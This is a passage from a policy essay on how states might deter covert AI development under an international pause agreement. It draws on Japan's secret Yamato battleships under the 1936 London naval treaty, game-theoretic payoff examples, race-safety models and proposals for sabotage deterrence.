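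Some Japanese officials still hoped to prevent the escalation. Around the beginning of March, the Japanese ambassador in London went to the Foreign Office on his own initiative and asked what assurances would make the escalation unnecessary. British officials told him that Japan would have to declare that it was building nothing outside the treaty limits, give its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, which could stay secret, and warn of any change. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* records the exchange. Japan could not truthfully give the first assurance, because it had begun building the *Yamato* the previous November.

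The three governments had no proof. France said it could not confirm the reports. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, conceded in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938) that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship exceeding the limits, but he thought Japan's refusal to answer still affected American security. Later in March, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed telling the other governments that Japan's silence left "no alternative" to accepting the reports. The three governments invoked the clause at the end of the month.

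The London treaty therefore let its members act on Japan's refusal to answer, without needing evidence. They did not have to win an argument like the one over anthrax, which the Soviet Union kept going for more than a decade by denying everything. An AI agreement could similarly allow the parties to resume work when one of them refuses an inspection.

### What secrecy gained Japan

Hull wanted no upper limit on the size or guns of American battleships. In January 1939 the US Navy completed designs for two ships of 45,000 tons with nine 16-inch guns each, according to *United States Replies To Japan With Mammoth Men o' War*. The newspaper called them America's answer to the reported Japanese "super ships". In May 1938 Congress had also authorized expanding the navy by about a fifth, but President Roosevelt had asked for this that January, before Japan refused to answer. Japan's war in China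 and German rearmament would have led to some expansion in any case. The hidden Japanese battleships most clearly affected the design of American ones.

The Americans based the design of their response on incorrect estimates of the ship. The estimates in the table come from NavWeaps, except for the one from November 1941, which comes from a US National Archives record reported on a warship research blog (2024). The blog also gives the true figures.

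| Date | Source of the estimate | Displacement in tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1938 | British, German and French attachés in Tokyo | 45,000 | Probably twelve 16-inch |
| November 1941 | American attaché in Tokyo | 40,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| October 1942 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 35,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| February 1944 | American experts, from an aerial photograph | At least 60,000 | 18-inch |
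| August 1944 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 40,000 | Smaller than 18-inch |
| **Actual** | | **62,315** | **Nine 18.1-inch** |

American estimates were less accurate in 1942 than the attachés' guesses had been four years earlier. One reason was that the Japanese navy called the guns "special type 40 cm", which suggested a caliber of 16 inches. Intercepting the phrase in 1943 reinforced the Americans' mistake. In 1944 ship designers worked out the right size from a photograph, but then argued that such a ship would be impractical. A captured Japanese sailor helped settle the matter by repeating his navy's jokes about the name.

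In 1909 and 1960, governments armed against a threat they had overestimated. In this case they underestimated it, because the rival had hidden how large its ships were, though not that they existed. Even when a victim state knows about a covert project, its worst-case estimate of that project may still be too low.

The deception brought Japan very little. *Yamato*'s guns could fire 45,000 yards, against 42,000 for the best American guns, but American aircraft sank both battleships, which had contributed little to the war. The Panama Canal did not firmly limit the size of American battleships either. In 1940 the US Navy ordered five that were too wide for its locks, though it later canceled them. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, a thesis on American intelligence between the wars, finds that the Americans misjudged Japanese technology but correctly judged Japan's industrial weakness. The second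 judgment mattered more because the Americans planned for a long war of attrition.

Japan could hide a gun, but it could not hide the size of its economy or change the size of the American economy. Its leaders foresaw the danger of an American build-up and responded with concealment.

### Hiding better instead of complying

The same could happen under an AI agreement. The threat of mobilization makes being caught worse for a government, which can respond by complying or by making detection less likely.

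In the earlier payoff example, a cheater gains 100 if it succeeds and has a 60 percent chance of being detected. Suppose it could instead run a smaller project that gains 55 but has a 40 percent chance of being detected. Detection still brings an ordinary loss of 30 and an even chance of a mobilization that lowers the cheater's payoff by 100.

| Cheater's choice | Expected payoff if it fears no mobilization | Expected payoff if it fears mobilization |
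|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 0 |
| Larger project | +22 | −8 |
| Smaller, better hidden project | +21 | +1 |

Without the threat of mobilization, the cheater slightly prefers the larger project. The threat makes that project no longer worth the risk, but the cheater still chooses the smaller one over compliance. The threat therefore almost halves what the cheater can gain from cheating, without preventing it.

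Concealment that slows a project still hurts the victim state if it delays detection long enough. A project running at 0.3 of normal speed, with 15 months before the victim state responds, builds a head start of 4.5 standard months. If it slows to 0.2 to stay hidden and delays the response by another year, its head start grows to 5.4. In this example, slowing down increases the cheater's head start only if it delays detection by more than seven and a half months.

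In *Conceal or Reveal?*, political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a secret military capability when it can be duplicated and when the rival may be unable to counter it. Revealing it can then impress the rival without giving away the state's only advantage.

Neither condition held for Japan. It was relying mainly on the *Yamato* design to offset a larger fleet, and the United States had the shipyards to respond. A covert AI project would usually be in the same position, since it is valuable for a lead that a rival with more chips could erase. Khrushchev, by contrast, could boast about his missiles partly because he had few real ones to protect. Green and Long's argument therefore implies that a cheater has more reason to hide when the victim state is better at mobilizing.

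Secrecy also has disadvantages for the cheater. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, notes that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because nobody has practiced with it in realistic conditions. A covert AI project could test its models internally, but it would miss the mistakes that millions of customers find. Holmes also argues that a government can reveal a capability while concealing its technical details.

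That advice suits the victim state, which has to make its threat visible. It could publish how many chips it would move to research after a violation, and pass the necessary laws in advance. A rival can do little to counter a large stock of chips, so announcing it gives the rival little advantage. The victim state should, however, keep its methods of detecting violations secret.

### Would a frightened victim state restart?

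A government that signed an agreement because it thinks advanced AI is dangerous may not want to build it after its rival cheats. Iklé described the victim state's response as a double sacrifice, because the state spends money and is less safe in a sharper arms race. With AI, the sacrifice would also include the risk that the state's own project causes a catastrophe. A cheater that understands this might not take the threat of mobilization seriously.

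Gan gives an exact condition for when restarting is worthwhile. A victim state that has found a violation can keep waiting, in which case the cheater develops the technology alone, or it can restart and race. Restarting is the better choice if

(chance of surviving the race) × (share of control) × (value of control)

is greater than

(extra development cost) + (extra chance of catastrophe) × (value of survival apart from control).

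In Gan's example, the race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the victim state expects half of the control over the technology, and full control is worth 4. The expected benefit of restarting is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2. Restarting costs an extra 0.6 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent. Survival is worth 1, so the expected cost is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The victim state restarts because the benefit exceeds the cost.

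The next table changes one input at a time until the two sides are equal and the threat fails.

| Input | Value in Gan's example | Value at which the threat fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if both countries race | 40% | About 53% |
| Victim state's share of control after a race | 50% | 33% |
| Value of full control | 4 | 2.7 |
| Value of survival apart from control | 1 | 3 |
| Cost of development | 0.8 | 1.2 |

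The result is fairly sensitive to how likely the victim state's leaders think a race is to end in catastrophe. If they come to believe that catastrophe is slightly more likely than not, they should keep waiting. The result also depends on the share of control they expect to end up with, which may be less than a third if they detect the project late. Late detection can therefore make the victim state less willing to respond as well as less likely to win.

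Gan bases his model of AI progress on an AI Futures Project scenario, but his example assumes much lower risks than that scenario does. In the scenario, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. With a risk that high, the leader would rather wait than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement then works only until month 10.4, when the shrinking response window makes enough monitoring too expensive.

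A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't solve the problem. In a milder version, where a race has a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the victim state would restart from the first day. But the countries then gain so little from pausing that they will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring is half the price. Mobilization therefore supports an agreement best when governments fear a race enough to want the agreement, but would still leave it if the other side cheated.

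One reasonable answer to this objection is that waiting does not make the victim state safe, because the cheater's AI could cause the same catastrophe. If the cheater's project alone were as dangerous as a race, restarting would add no risk, and in Gan's example the threat to restart would remain credible until the chance of catastrophe reached 70 percent. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competition between companies, finds that when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop only if its rivals stop too. A victim state might likewise restart because the cheating has already spoiled the benefit of stopping.

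A surge is harder to justify than an ordinary restart. Suppose it would raise the victim state's share of control from 50 to 70 percent and its development cost from 0.8 to 1.0. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 40 percent, Gan's payoff formula gives 1.28 for the surge and 1.0 for an ordinary race. But if moving faster raises that chance above about 47 percent, the ordinary race is better. A cheater might therefore believe that the victim state would restart but doubt that it would mobilize.

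### A cheater that is nearly finished

The threat of mobilization also deters less as the covert project gets closer to the decisive threshold, because a government that expects to win in two months has little reason to worry about what its rival could build in two years.

The earlier model of a race gives an estimate of when this happens. Both sides start 18 standard months from the threshold, and the covert project runs at 0.3 of normal speed. Suppose the cheater switches to normal speed on the day of detection, while the victim state needs three months to restart. With a surge multiplier of 2, the victim state reaches the threshold 12 months after detection. The cheater gets there first if it did more than 6 standard months of work before detection, which takes more than 20 months of hiding.

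A multiplier of 1.5 shortens this dangerous period for the cheater to 10 months, and a multiplier of 3 extends it to 30 months. The cheater would lose the race if it were exposed during this period, but afterwards it can win by no longer hiding its work and moving as fast as possible.

The threat of mobilization may still keep a government from starting a covert project, because it would have to get through the whole period of danger. A government that has already hidden its project for 19 months faces almost no further danger. Detection at that point could push a cautious cheater to speed up, because the surge it feared is coming anyway. In April 1938 Japanese naval officials said that an American move to larger battleships would compel Japan to build bigger ones. Japan was already doing so, but the American decision gave it a public justification.

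A threat gives the other side a reason to stop only if stopping avoids the punishment, so the victim state could offer to halt its surge if the cheater opened the project to inspectors. But this offer would be hard to believe. The United States continued its missile build-up after it learned that the missile gap did not exist, and a cheater might expect an AI surge to continue in the same way.

All of this assumes that some lead in AI would be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon doubts it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even very advanced AI would not allow a reliable first strike that destroyed a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, or a perfect defense against them, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys and move its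 weapons unpredictably. If he is right, a nuclear-armed victim state could survive losing the race and keep building, so a cheater would have to take the victim's later mobilization more seriously. The argument is less reassuring about an AI that escapes its developers' control.

### What information does to a race

Exposure also changes how carefully both countries work. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to be first with a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a fixed research capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A state's performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The winner's safety level is the chance that the technology works without a disaster that hurts both states.

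Two other numbers matter. "Enmity" measures how bad it is to lose to the rival. "Decisiveness" measures how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 0, the winner is random, and at very high values the better-performing state almost always wins.

Emery-Xu and his colleagues compare races in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or their own and their rival's. The last two cases most closely match a hidden project and an exposed one. Learning a rival's capability can lead states to take more or less care over safety. If they discover a wide gap, they have less reason to compete and can put more effort into safety, but if they discover they are nearly equal, they cut safety sharply because a small sacrifice of it may decide the race.

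In the extreme case where even the smallest lead decides the race, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of one half. A gap of 0.09 gives one tenth, so the leader would have a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster if it won. The trailing state chooses a level a tenth as high as the leader's.

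Public knowledge of states' capabilities makes the race safer overall unless decisiveness is high. In the paper's main numerical example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, states would be safer not knowing each other's capabilities once decisiveness exceeds 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning.

The size of the gap between the cheater and the victim state complicates the case for mobilization. A victim that discovers it is far behind may compete less instead of surging. One that discovers a narrow gap has more reason to respond, but both sides take the greatest risks in a close race. A successful surge narrows a wide gap, and so can make the race more dangerous.

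The risk grows further when both projects could cause a disaster, as two AI programs could. In a version of the model where neither state knows its capability and both contribute equally to overall safety, states with enmity at 0.9 choose a safety level up to 45 percent lower than when only the winner's safety matters. They choose less safety because each state bears the whole burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival.

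The paper illustrates the model with four historical cases. It describes the space race as a public contest between near equals, and the missile gap as a private one in which the United States thought it was far behind. States that forgo nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty illustrate a wide gap that everyone can see. South Africa secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals, who did not know how far behind they were.

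South Africa's success supports the worry that a cheater who fears a response will choose secrecy. The other cases are less convincing. The Soviet Union kept a large lead in heavy rockets for years after Sputnik, so it is debatable whether the space race was close. The model holds research capability fixed, so a state can speed up only by giving up safety, whereas a real victim state could also add chips and researchers. The model is better evidence about how dangerous a close race would be than about whether a victim state would mobilize.

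### Sabotage instead of a surge

A victim state could also respond by slowing the cheater down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to gain dominance through AI has its project sabotaged by rivals before it succeeds. The rivals might use spies or cyberattacks to spoil a training run or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and his colleagues think such sabotage is relatively easy, and that the threat of it already constrains the leading AI powers.

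Sabotage avoids some of the problems of mobilization. A frightened victim state can damage its rival's project without building dangerous AI itself. An attack can also take effect within days, which matters if the cheater is close to the threshold. In the earlier example of a project detected after a year, an attack that delayed the cheater by four and a half months would let the victim state catch up without a surge.

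But the victim state has to know where to attack. Satellite images or an informant might prove that a covert project exists without revealing all its sites, and the cheater may have copied its models elsewhere. A surge works even if nobody locates the project. MAIM is better suited to an open race, in which everyone knows where the largest data centers are.

Those open data centers also matter after exposure, because the cheater would need their declared chips to speed up. If sabotage kept it from using them, the covert project would stay slow, and the victim state could win without a surge. Attacking known sites might therefore be more useful than hunting for hidden ones, but it would be a much more serious act, because the known sites would be serving the cheater's hospitals, banks and businesses.

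An attack could start a war. Hendrycks and his colleagues want governments to agree on clear steps of escalation, make data centers more transparent and build them far from cities. Kreps and her colleagues discuss why deterrence through the threat of attack may be unstable. The political scientist Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, true or not, so a government might attack a project that was no threat. Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

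Mueller also describes how a state could protect its AI projects from attack. It could strengthen or conceal its facilities, threaten retaliation, or reassure its rivals, for example by sharing technology. Retaliation is a weak threat against covert sabotage, because the victim of a cyberattack may not know who carried it out. A state that fears an attack also has reason to hide its data centers, and as with mobilization, this concealment makes an agreement harder to verify.

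In addition to sabotage, Hendrycks and his colleagues want states to build more of their own chips and become more competitive in AI, which would make a later surge easier. A victim state could sabotage the cheater's project to gain a few months, then use that time to mobilize. But it would have to expect the cheater to retaliate, and the chips it needed for the surge would be an obvious target.
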